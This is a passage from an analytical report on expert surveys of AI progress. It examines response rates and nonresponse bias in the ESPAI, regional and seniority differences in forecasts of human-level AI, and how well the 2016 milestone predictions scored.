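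The list misses researchers who published nothing that year, engineers who build AI systems without writing papers, and people who publish elsewhere, such as specialists in computational linguistics, who have their own conferences. The most important gap is probably the staff of the companies that build the most advanced models, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues, as the team behind the 2024 wave acknowledges. Other methods of recruitment also reach few of these employees. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) selected 272 experts by their experience or publications on AI risk, and only 9 of them (4% of those who named their type of employer) worked at such a company.

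These employees may well expect human-level AI sooner than academics do. Portfolio notes that the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. The heads need to sell products and impress investors, so their staff may be more cautious than they are.

Even so, adding the missing staff would not move the ESPAI's date much. If they make up 5% of the field and are all certain that HLMI will arrive by 2047, including them would raise the 2023 survey's average probability of arrival by that year from 50% to 52.5%. The average curve rises by very roughly one percentage point a year around 2047, so the date would move two or three years earlier. Their absence matters more if they know something others don't, as they may, because they work with systems that outsiders haven't seen. But an average of all respondents would give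 that knowledge no extra weight.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who think AI research is at a dead end are less likely to go into it, and those who come to think so may leave. A perfect response rate wouldn't correct this, because surveys that choose invitees by their AI publications don't invite these people.

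The choice of whom to ask can shift the predicted date by decades. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh suspected that specialists in general AI were predisposed to expect it early, so he surveyed AI and robotics researchers who didn't focus on it. His AI researchers gave a date of 2061, while Müller and Bostrom's pooled respondents had given 2040. Walsh's survey came about four years later, after advances in deep learning that might have led researchers to expect an earlier date.

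The Forecasting Research Institute found smaller differences in 2026 when it asked three groups to predict when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

### Response rates

The ESPAI's response rate has fallen with each wave. It was 21% in 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, then 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

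Part of the last drop may come from how the teams counted. The 10% is a share of all the addresses the 2024 team sent invitations to, while the 15% probably leaves out invitations that never arrived. The 2023 rate was below 14% as a share of that year's full list.

The 2024 figure also counts 472 responses (out of 2,052) from people the team had invited by mistake and left out of the analysis. The response rate among the intended population is therefore uncertain. If the wrongly invited answered as often as everyone else, about 4,600 of the 19,874 invitations went to the wrong people, and the rate among the rest was still 10%. If they answered less often, because the survey had little to do with their work, more of the invitations were mistakes and the true rate was higher. The true rate was at least about 8%, which is the remaining 1,580 responses as a share of all invitations.

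These response rates are normal for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% and larger invitation lists tended to get lower rates. Based on that analysis, a list of more than 20,000 people would be expected to get a rate of around 10%. When Michael and colleagues surveyed authors in computational linguistics in 2022, 327 of a target population of 6,323 took part, or about 5%. But surveys with normal response rates can still suffer from nonresponse bias.

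### How far off the answers could be

A low response rate does no harm if the people who answer think like the people who don't. The error in an average depends on both the rate and the difference in views:

error = (1 − r) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

Here r is the response rate. The formula applies directly to the ESPAI because its aggregate forecast for any year is an average of probabilities. In 2023, r was 0.15 and the respondents gave HLMI an average probability of 50% by 2047. If the non-respondents would have averaged 40%, the error would be 0.85 × 10, or 8.5 percentage points, and the average for everyone contacted would be 41.5%.

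Nobody knows what the non-respondents would have said, and the response rate alone puts only loose limits on how far the respondents' median could be from the median of everyone invited. If 15 of 100 invited researchers answer, their median 50% year for HLMI could fall anywhere from about the 7.5th percentile of the whole group, if the 15 with the earliest years answer, to about the 92.5th, if the 15 with the latest years do.

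| Wave | Response rate | Where the respondents' median could lie among all those contacted |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 11th to 89th percentile |
| 2022 | 17% | 8.5th to 91.5th |
| 2023 | 15% | 7.5th to 92.5th |
| 2024 | 10% | 5th to 95th |

The 2016 survey had twice the response rate of the 2024 one, but this protected it only slightly better against the worst case, in which everyone who didn't answer would have fallen on the same side of the respondents' median. Even if half of those invited had answered, that median could be anywhere from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the whole invited group.

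The worst case is absurd, since it requires people to decide whether to answer purely by when they expect HLMI, but a milder bias is more plausible. Suppose half of those contacted expect HLMI fairly early and half fairly late, and the early half answer twice as often, at 20% against 10%. The overall response rate is still 15%, but two thirds of the respondents now come from the early half. If the two halves' average probabilities for 2047 differ by 50 percentage points, the survey overstates the average by about 8 points. The published date of 2047 would then be roughly eight years too early.

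The argument that the real bias is small relies on indirect evidence, most of which is in AI Impacts' FAQ. The FAQ is largely a reply to critics who suspect that people worried about AI were more likely to take the survey and so inflated its estimates of extinction risk. Some of its evidence is therefore of little use for judging bias in the forecast dates for human-level AI.

### Skipped questions and early exits

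Skipped questions are the smallest part of the problem. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the questionnaire, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even if everyone who gave up had expected HLMI later than everyone who finished, the finishers' median would be at about the 47.5th percentile of all who started. In 2022, when only 73% finished, the same calculation gives the 36.5th percentile. These limits on how far dropouts could shift the median apply to both timelines and risk.

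Completion was much lower in the survey on peer review, where 2,385 of 4,102 people (58%) finished. Most of the others stopped within the first five questions. Including the unfinished questionnaires did not change the distribution of answers to any question by more than 3%. So at least on that subject, machine learning researchers who quit early did not answer very differently from those who finished.

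AI Impacts also treats its high completion rate as evidence about the people who never started the survey. It argues that if many researchers had declined because they objected to questions about extinction, others should have quit when they reached those questions, and very few did. This is reasonable, but people who have already spent ten minutes on a questionnaire and expect to be paid for it have more reason to put up with a question they dislike than people who are only looking at an email. The argument also has little bearing on timelines, since people knew from the invitation that the survey was about the future of AI.

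According to the FAQ, only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions in 2023 left without answering any. That is roughly 490 people, or about 3% of the nearly 16,000 who were contacted and didn't respond. The other 97% never saw the questions, so the questions can't have put them off. If opinions about AI influenced their decision, it was through the invitation or something they already knew about the survey.

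### The invitation and the payment

AI Impacts keeps the invitation vague so that people's views on risk won't affect whether they respond. In 2023 it described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention danger. This guards well against selection bias in the answers about extinction, but much less well in the predicted dates, because the timeline questions are about AI progress. A researcher who thinks human-level AI is close may find that subject more interesting than one who thinks it is a fantasy.

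Some people might guess more about the survey from the names and institutions on the invitation, several of which have ties to the AI safety community. AI Impacts has found that invitations with different logos and affiliations get similar response rates, which is mildly reassuring about both kinds of answer. The invitation also links to earlier surveys. AI Impacts says the linked pages don't give prominence to extinction, but anyone who followed the links would have found forecasts for HLMI.

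Paying respondents should make the answers on both timelines and risk more representative, because it gives people who don't care about the subject a reason to answer. In 2023, AI Impacts paid some 2,000 people about $50 each for around 15 minutes' work. It also announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. Grace and colleagues report that payment increased participation. The increase may have been uneven, since $50 means more to a doctoral student than to a senior researcher at a technology company.

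In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 24% of the people recontacted from the 2016 ESPAI replied, compared with 20% of the newly invited authors. If fixed opinions about AI determined who answers such surveys, people who had answered before should have been far more likely to reply. The small difference suggests that replying depends a lot on circumstances unrelated to timelines, such as a full inbox or an approaching deadline. This evidence is weak, because people change jobs and some of the 2016 email addresses had probably stopped working.

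### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts looked up the available demographic details of a large number of people who hadn't responded. Most groups had responded at similar rates, but women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and people with an undergraduate degree from Asia at 84% of it.

Women's lower response rate can't have moved the forecast date much, because women made up only about a tenth of those contacted. They responded at 66% of the overall rate, so they would be about 6.6% of respondents. Even if their average probability of HLMI by 2047 differed from men's by 20 percentage points, weighting women back up to a tenth would change the overall average by only about 0.7 points, equivalent to moving the date by less than a year.

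The shortage of respondents educated in Asia matters a little more. They expected HLMI earlier than others did, so having too few of them makes the published date too late. If they were half of those contacted and therefore 42% of respondents, and their average probability of HLMI by 2047 was 20 points higher than everyone else's, correcting the balance would add 1.6 points to the overall average and bring the date forward by a year or two.

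AI Impacts' comparison of respondents with people who didn't answer is some of the best evidence on timelines, because it makes it possible to estimate the correction for nonresponse. However, AI Impacts could look up only facts such as gender and education, not opinions. If, among men with American degrees, those who expect HLMI soon were twice as likely to respond, the two groups would match demographically but the estimated date would still be wrong.

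### People with strong views

AI Impacts thinks AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and some have written to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. To see how much these researchers could influence the results, AI Impacts looked at how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the highest level, which described the subject as a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it only "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5%, the same as in the whole sample.

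So enthusiasts and worriers didn't produce the 5% median. But the test isn't very sensitive, because people like round numbers and many write exactly 5%. AI Impacts calculated that even the 45th percentile of the answers was 5%, so a modest surplus of worried respondents could raise the average without changing the median.

The result also doesn't measure when people expect HLMI. A more relevant question asked how much thought respondents had given to the timing of smarter-than-human AI, and only 7.6% answered that they had thought about it extensively. If all of them were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047, removing them would lower the average probability for that year from 50% to about 46% and move the 50% date perhaps four years later. This limits how much people with a special interest in timelines could have affected the forecast, but it can't show whether thousands of researchers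 who have simply been impressed by recent AI were slightly more likely to respond.

Some people, at the other extreme, refuse to take part because of their opinions. Katja Grace knows of a few cases, and a tiny informal poll suggested they could make up as much as 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts it. If they did make up 10%, and all of them thought HLMI by 2047 impossible while the other non-respondents matched the respondents, the true average probability would be about 46%. That again makes the date about four years later.

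A direct test for non-response bias would be to pick a few hundred non-respondents at random and offer them much more money. Müller and Bostrom's personal emails to non-respondents brought in almost nobody, but several hundred dollars might work better. A cheaper test would compare people who answered the first invitation with those who needed several reminders. This assumes that reluctant respondents are more like the people who never answered. If the predicted dates grew steadily later with each reminder, the published date would probably be too early.

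### A larger survey with a lower response rate

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2025, about 53% more than took part in the 2023 ESPAI. Their response rate was 4%, so their median respondent could in principle lie anywhere from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of those invited. AI Impacts contrasts this with its own response rate of 15%. It adds that O'Donovan and colleagues chose the survey population themselves by a method outsiders can't check, reported no attempt to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, and apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires.

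AI Impacts has an obvious interest in this comparison, which it made while defending its own methods. Two of the contrasts have weakened since then, because in its 2024 results its own response rate fell to 10% and it excluded 23% of responses. It had a good reason to exclude them, since those people weren't eligible, but this shows that the share excluded is hard to interpret without the reason. The figures for O'Donovan and colleagues also imply around 100,000 invitations, and by the pattern Hamilton found, such a long list should get a lower response rate. The lack of any check on who answered is a more serious weakness, because with a 4% response rate, how far the results can be trusted depends almost entirely on such checks.

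### A poll of AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. Most attendees were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036.

The organizers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and copied the ESPAI's instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The closest ESPAI question is therefore the one about full automation of labor, which had a 2024 date of 2098. Part of the 65-year difference comes from the definition, since automating 90% of roles is much easier than automating all of them. The poll also took place fourteen months later.

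But the attendees are an extreme case of selection by opinion. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to build a career around its dangers and is unlikely to be invited to a summit about them. The latest 50% year any of the 59 gave was 2045, only three years after the ESPAI's average forecast for HLMI.

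## How forecasts differ by region, seniority and subfield

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 editions of the ESPAI, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Differences by seniority, employer or gender are much harder to establish, partly because the comparisons involve far fewer people.

### Where respondents took their first degree

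Grace and colleagues report that in their 2023 survey, respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Of the 1,609 people in their regional curves, 624 took their first degree in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere. If the curves for Asia and for everyone else are roughly parallel around the 50% mark, a 50% date of 2047 for all respondents implies about 2040 for those educated in Asia and about 2051 for the rest.

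The figures usually quoted for 2016 are about 30 years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for respondents educated in Asia and 74 years for those educated in North America. This 44-year gap isn't directly comparable with the 11-year gap in 2023, which is between Asia and all other regions combined. The 2016 sample was also much smaller, with 259 answers about HLMI.

Chance is a poor explanation for the 2023 gap. The pooled curve rises by very roughly one percentage point a year around 2047, so the 11-year gap corresponds to about 11 points of probability. Individual answers vary widely, with a standard deviation of perhaps 35 points, but chance alone would typically make the averages of groups this large differ by only about 2 points.

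Testing many traits at once makes a fluke more likely. Grace and colleagues compared five traits (gender, region, citations, year of starting a PhD, and industry or academia) with two kinds of forecast, the arrival of HLMI and its overall outcome. If none of the traits mattered and the ten tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Repeated flukes are much less likely. If a trait had no effect, the chance that a given comparison would be significant in the same direction in three independent surveys is about 1 in 32,000.

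Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2019 survey. They used a regression, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant, to predict the logarithm of the wait each person forecast for a 50% chance of human-level AI. The coefficient for a degree from Asia rather than North America was −0.472. Since e^(−0.472) is about 0.62, the typical wait was 38% shorter, or 31 years where a similar person educated in North America would say 50. Zhang and colleagues report that it was 49% shorter, apparently because they read a coefficient of −0.495 from a fuller version of the model as a percentage.

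They ask anyone who cites this result to mention that it isn't statistically significant after Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard for each result when more results are tested. Their finding that the fixed-probabilities framing shortens forecasts isn't significant after the correction either, although the ESPAI has found that effect in three waves. With only 289 respondents and so many traits, the correction can easily cause real differences to be missed. The regional difference is credible mainly because several surveys have found it.

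### What the regional gap could mean

The surveys record where respondents took their first degree, not where they grew up, where they live or who employs them. Someone who took a first degree in Beijing and a doctorate in Toronto and now works in California counts as educated in Asia.

Zhang and colleagues use where a researcher took their first degree as a stand-in for nationality, because students often take that degree in the country where they were born. They warn that this can misclassify up to 20% of people. If forecasts depend on nationality and a fifth of each group belongs in the other, a true gap of about 18 years would appear as a gap of 11 years.

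Zhang and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting for gender and years since the degree, which matters because respondents educated in Asia may be younger. The gap hardly changed, from 38% to 39%, when they also adjusted for citations, type of employer, conference and question format. (Their table marks it as still significant before correction, although their text says that only the question format was.) None of these factors is therefore likely to explain much of the gap.

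Their model didn't include subfield or current country, so either could explain part of the difference. Respondents may also have absorbed different attitudes to technology while growing up, or read "every task" differently in a second language. Asia is also a broad category, which could hide large differences between, say, China, India and Japan.

In 2023, respondents educated in Asia gave a median probability of 15% to an extremely good long-run outcome of HLMI, compared with 10% among those educated in North America. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was also higher, at 10% compared with 5%. These answers don't fit general optimism about AI very well. Perhaps respondents educated in Asia expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad.

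### Correcting for an underrepresented group

In 2023, people in Asia responded to the survey at 84% of the overall rate. The 84% apparently covers people who live or work in Asia, while the 11-year gap is for people who studied there. If we treat the two groups as one, we can roughly estimate how much their lower response rate affects the published date.

People educated in Asia made up 624 of 1,609 respondents, or 38.8%. If they answered at 84% of the overall rate, their share of everyone contacted was 38.8 ÷ 0.84, or 46.2%. The survey therefore underrepresented them by 7.4 percentage points. As long as the curves are parallel and fairly straight near the middle, the pooled date is close to a weighted average of the groups' dates, so the correction is

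shift = (share of those contacted − share of respondents) × gap

Correcting for the lower response rate would move the pooled 50% year by 0.074 × 11, or 0.8 years, from 2047 to about 2046. The table shows the shift for lower response rates or a gap twice as large.

| Group's response rate, relative to the overall rate | Share of those contacted | Shift with an 11-year gap | Shift with a 22-year gap |
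|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 46% | 0.8 years earlier | 1.6 years earlier |
| 66% | 59% | 2.2 years earlier | 4.4 years earlier |
| 50% | 78% | 4.3 years earlier | 8.5 years earlier |

The same arithmetic applies to changes between survey waves. About a quarter of the 2016 respondents whom Zhang and colleagues recontacted had a degree from Asia (14% of the 84 who replied and 29% of the 268 who didn't). By 2023 the share was 39%. With an 11-year gap between the forecasts of respondents with Asian degrees and those of the others, that change alone would move the pooled date about a year and a half earlier, out of a total shift of 14 years. It would account for more if the gap was wider in 2016.

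### Seniority

Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citations or time in the field on forecasts for HLMI. They divided 229 respondents into four groups by citation count, with 53 to 63 people in each, and 208 respondents into four groups by time in the field, with 36 to 65 in each.

The groups are so small, and their answers so scattered, that the most and least cited quarters of respondents would have to differ by about 13 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. A seniority gap as large as the regional one could easily have gone undetected. Grace and colleagues wrote in their preprint that most demographic factors "showed minimal influence". In the published version, they wrote instead that most showed no statistically significant association, which is as much as samples this small can support.

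The 2019 survey doesn't settle the matter either. The table converts some of Zhang and colleagues' regression results into percentages, with 95% ranges that make no allowance for the number of comparisons. (The figure for citations assumes natural logarithms.)

| Comparison | Difference in typical wait | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Degree from Asia, not North America | 38% shorter | 60% shorter to 2% shorter |
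| Degree from Europe, not North America | 19% shorter | 52% shorter to 39% longer |
| Women and others, compared with men | 31% shorter | 59% shorter to 17% longer |
| Academia, not industry | 9% longer | 22% shorter to 53% longer |
| Ten times as many citations | 11% longer | 31% shorter to 79% longer |
| One step more familiar with AI safety | 15% longer | 7% shorter to 42% longer |

Seniority may matter slightly more for views about danger. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The share was 54% among those with at least five years in their field, 51% with at least ten and 48% with at least twenty. There was no such pattern for citations. The share was 59% among respondents with at least 1,000 citations and 56% among those with at least 10,000. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect.

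If seniority makes no difference to the HLMI date, critics can't dismiss the 2047 forecast as the guess of inexperienced doctoral students, and giving professors' answers extra weight wouldn't change it. Seniority might make no difference because research teaches people little about forecasting, or because the relevant evidence is public and students have read the same papers as their supervisors.

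Senior researchers could be better forecasters than junior ones even if both groups gave the same average forecast. Suppose four professors predict waits of 20, 25, 35 and 40 years, and four students predict 5, 10, 50 and 55. Both groups average 30 years. If HLMI does take 30 years, the professors are wrong by 7.5 years on average and the students by 22.5. Testing for this kind of expertise would require comparing the spread of each group's answers and, eventually, their accuracy.

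Nor would it show that AI researchers know no more than the public, since everyone in the comparison had published at a leading venue.

### Employer and gender

Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the HLMI dates forecast by researchers in industry and academia, but they don't report the dates separately. The median respondent in industry gave a 12.75% chance of an extremely good long-run outcome and the median academic 10%, while both gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. People in industry were less likely to answer the survey, so the pooled date would be biased if their forecasts differed from those of academics. But if they made up a fifth of non-respondents, even an 11-year gap between the two groups' forecasts would move the pooled date by less than a year.

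Women generally gave less extreme forecasts than men of how good or bad HLMI would be, but their forecasts of when it would arrive did not differ significantly. The 2019 estimate that women expected a 31% shorter wait than men rests on only about 26 women, because women make up about a tenth of the field.

### Venue and subfield

The closest the ESPAI comes to comparing subfields is comparing publication venues, some of which cover AI more broadly than others. In 2023, people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and people who had published only at the four newer venues gave HLMI dates that differed by a quarter of a year, far less than chance could produce.

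The dates for full automation of labor differed by 6.3 years, which is small for such a distant and uncertain forecast. But 35 of the 38 differences that Grace and colleagues list are under seven months, which is suspiciously small. Each task had only about 250 answers, so even two random halves of the sample should have differed by more than seven months on the harder tasks. The listed figures may therefore not be simple differences in years between two separate groups.

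Zhang and colleagues' regression is even less informative about venues. Everyone in their sample had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and only ten people had published at both, so the model can barely separate each conference's effect from the baseline.

Broad venues may also hide differences between specialties. Robotics researchers might expect later dates than language researchers because they see how badly machines handle physical work, but both can publish at the same conferences. The clearest difference by specialty is in the older surveys, where people who worked on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did.

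### Prior thought about the subject

In the 2019 survey, researchers who were more familiar with AI safety gave slightly later dates, though the difference could easily be chance. By contrast, forecasts from the 2026 summit on existential risk were very early. Building a career on the arguments for AI risk requires much more confidence that the problem is urgent than knowing about them does.

In the same regression, the only significant predictor among the traits related to work and experience was *missing* information about familiarity with AI safety. People who hadn't supplied it predicted waits 41% shorter than otherwise similar people did. There is no obvious reason for this, and with so many predictors, one significant result by chance is unsurprising.

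The 2023 results conflict on whether respondents who had thought more about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines expected worse long-run outcomes. In one of Grace and colleagues' tables, 71% of the 1,113 respondents who had thought about these impacts a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought about them little. Another table lists a median of 5% both for people who had thought more and for people who had thought less, but a group in which 71% answer above 10% must have a median above 10%.

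The mistake is probably in the percentages. If they were correct, these two groups would make up nearly all of the 38% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and almost none of that 38% would be people who had thought about the subject a moderate amount.

### Disagreement within groups

Even the regional difference is a poor guide to what any one researcher thinks. In a randomly chosen pair of respondents, one educated in Asia and one elsewhere, the one educated in Asia would give the higher probability of HLMI by 2047 only about 60% of the time. Place of study accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in individual answers.

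Researchers may not realize how much they disagree. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how much their view of when HLMI would exist differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% said "a lot", while 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% "not much". Yet respondents' forecasts for HLMI varied widely.

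## How the testable predictions turned out

It will be years before anyone can check the ESPAI's dates for HLMI. But since 2016 researchers have also forecast narrower milestones, and many of those dates have passed, so the researchers now have something close to a track record.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70% isn't simply right if the event happens or wrong if it doesn't. The usual way to grade a set of such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between the probabilities and the outcomes:

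B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to event *i*, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose Mara gives an 80% chance that a machine will win a poker tournament by some date and a 30% chance that one will fold laundry by then. By that date, a machine has won a tournament but none has folded laundry. Her squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and her Brier score is their average, 0.065.

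Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33. Exaggerating worsens the expected score. If Mara believes an event has an 80% chance and writes p, her expected score is 0.8(1 − p)² + 0.2p², which is lowest when p is 0.8.

Forecasters also need good *calibration*, which means that events they consider 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events will happen. For example, if three in ten milestones arrive on time, someone who gives every milestone a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated.

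### What counts as feasible

The predictions are also hard to score because the ESPAI asks only whether a leading laboratory could do a task within a year if it chose to. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but a task that nobody has demonstrated may be feasible too, since laboratories may not have been interested in it.

Several milestones are tasks that few laboratories would bother to attempt. One is beating the best players at new levels of *Angry Birds*, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. Another is beating the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played. Grace and colleagues note in that question that the champion Lee Sedol has probably played 50,000 games, while DeepMind's program AlphaGo probably played a hundred million against itself. A company that has already beaten the champions has little commercial reason to do it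 again with fewer training games.

Other milestones have vague standards. The telephone banking milestone requires a machine to serve customers as well as human operators do "without annoying customers more than humans", and judging that would take a careful trial.

### The 2016 forecasts, scored in 2023

Six and a half years after the first wave, Levermore (2023) graded its forecasts for the 32 narrow milestones in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, using the median answers from the fixed-probabilities framing. Because a laboratory might need a year to achieve a feasible task, he compared what had been publicly achieved by February 2023 with what respondents had expected to be feasible after five and a half years. He warned that this probably undercounts feasible tasks, since laboratories may not have tried some and may have kept quiet about others. An undercount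 would make the researchers look too optimistic about the pace of progress.

He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, with a 90% range of 7 to 15 to reflect his uncertainty. The forecasts implied that about 9 would have happened. The table groups the milestones by the probability that the median answers gave them, using the verdicts in Levermore's revised version.

| Probability of being feasible after 5.5 years | Milestones | Happened |
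|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The predictions look decently calibrated, though 32 milestones is a small sample. Six out of 20 is 30%, in the middle of the range for that group. Three out of seven is slightly below the range for its group, but one more success would have brought it within range.

The Brier score was 0.19 in the first version and 0.21 after Levermore changed two verdicts. He decided that machines had not met the milestone for the strategy game *StarCraft* after all, and that they had met the one for explaining their moves in computer games. Only the second change affected the score. The forecast for *StarCraft* was 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met, whereas a 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

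One milestone was for AI to write a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Levermore counted it as not met. When a commenter objected that teachers were already receiving suspiciously good work, Levermore had ChatGPT write about the whaling industry, the survey's own example, and sent the essay to a history teacher. The teacher gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. Counting this one milestone as met would raise the revised score from 0.21 to 0.24. Levermore later wrote that he thought GPT-4, the next model, did meet the standard.

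Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. Joining the three median answers for each milestone in his table with straight lines gives a rough probability that it would be feasible after five and a half years. By this estimate, respondents expected about two of the eight milestones about written language and code to be feasible by then, and four were. They expected about three of the seven about winning games to be feasible, but only poker was. They expected about one of the three that need a robot body to be feasible, and none was.

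The result for games is the least trustworthy of these, because laboratories are most likely to have stopped working on games. They have more reason to keep working on robotics, since a machine that folds laundry as fast as a shop assistant would be worth a lot of money.

### How impressive is 0.21?

Levermore concluded that the experts "did a fairly good job of forecasting". His comparisons support this less well than they seem to.

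Giving all 32 milestones the same 31% chance, the share that eventually happened, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew that share in 2016, but the researchers' own forecasts implied about 28%, and giving every milestone that chance would have scored 0.22. So by this measure, the researchers' opinions about which tasks would come sooner added almost no accuracy beyond their estimate of the overall pace.

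Levermore tested those opinions by randomly reassigning the forecasts among the milestones, which gave a worse score of 0.31. But he did this only once, and 0.31 is worse than the average over all possible reassignments, which is about 0.27. Roughly one in nine reassignments does at least as well as the real forecasts, so the real forecasts' score is weak evidence that researchers knew which tasks were easier.

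He also tested whether the predicted dates were too early or too late by lengthening and shortening every predicted wait. Both changes made the score worse. But he had rounded each probability down to the nearest one that respondents had been asked about, so a task with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten counted as 10% until year ten. The last column of the table uses straight lines between the answers instead.

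| Forecasts | Levermore's revised score | Score with straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| As given | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Every wait divided by 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Every wait divided by 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

With straight-line interpolation, the forecasts as given do no better than versions 20% longer or shorter. Rounding exaggerated the difference because thirteen milestones reached a 10% chance at exactly five years, just inside the cut-off, and lengthening the forecasts by 20% moved all of them past it. The data are some evidence that the forecasts weren't far too late, since much earlier dates would have scored worse, but they can't show that the researchers got the pace right to within 20%.

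### The milestones in late 2026

The first survey's median answers gave 28 of the 32 milestones at least even odds of being feasible by the summer of 2026, ten years after the survey. On the straight-line reading, they imply that about 18 should be feasible by then. The researchers would therefore look too optimistic unless a new scoring counted at least eight more feasible milestones than Levermore did.

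The ten-year mark also makes it possible to score the other half of the 2016 respondents, who gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years. Levermore had to leave them out because none of those dates had arrived. Scoring both halves could help show which way of asking the question produces more accurate forecasts. For example, the median respondent who was asked for years gave AI a 50% chance of producing a song good enough for the US top forty within ten years, while the median respondent who was asked for probabilities gave it 27.5%. In a sample of ten milestones, Levermore found that asking for probabilities at fixed years produced later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two, so there should be enough differences to compare.

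The table lists eleven milestones. The 2016 dates are median answers from the fixed-probabilities framing, except the truck driver date, which comes from the published aggregate forecast. Grace and colleagues plot the 2022 and 2023 dates on charts but give only some of them as numbers. The 2023 column combines the stated dates with the order of the tasks on the chart. The next column shows how much the typical wait shortened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, in the fixed-probabilities framing, instead of the 2022 dates.

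| Milestone | 50% year, 2016 | 50% year, 2023 | Wait shorter than in 2022 by | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate text as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | by 2028 | 2.7 years | Not met in February 2023 (Levermore); probably feasible now |
| Write a history essay that gets high grades | 2023 | by 2028 | 1.2 years | Not met in February 2023; GPT-4 meets it, according to Levermore |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | by 2028 | 2.5 years | Met by February 2023 (Levermore) |
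| Build a website that handles payments | not asked | by 2028 | new in 2023 | Probably feasible |
| Download and fine-tune a language model | not asked | by 2028 | new in 2023 | Probably feasible |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | by about 2030 | 0.7 years | Not met in February 2023 (Levermore); uncertain now |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | about 2030 | 6.1 years | Not met in February 2023 (Levermore); hard to judge |
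| Match the best entrants in the Putnam Competition | 2051 | early 2030s | 2.9 years | Not met in February 2023 (Levermore); probably feasible now |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 2026 | early 2030s | 3.5 years | Not met in February 2023 (Levermore); uncertain now |
| Replace truck drivers | 2027 | after 2033 | no change | Uncertain |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | not asked | about 2050 | new in 2023 | Claimed in September 2026; no independent verification found by October |

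"Probably feasible" is this report's inference, not a published finding. For the payment site, the fine-tuning and the Putnam Competition, it is based mainly on the mathematical work that OpenAI reported in September 2026. If the company's agents can carry out a mathematics research project and write it up in a form that software can check, a laboratory like OpenAI could very likely build a payment page within a year. For translation, the inference is based on how much language models have improved since early 2023.

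Between 2016 and 2023, researchers moved their forecasts for the Putnam Competition and the bestseller more than a decade earlier, and those for the race and the laundry several years later, in line with the errors that Levermore found. The 2016 column uses medians and the 2023 column uses mean curves, so small differences between them mean little. For the bestseller, for example, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives an aggregate forecast of 2049 but a median answer of 2046. Of the changes since 2022 in the table, only those for the bestseller and the race were statistically significant.

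Of the 2016 forecasts, the Putnam one looks the most clearly too late. Even the year by which it gave a 10% chance of success was 2031. According to a report on the state of AI cited by Grace and colleagues, machines still trailed people in competition mathematics in April 2024. Three months later, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

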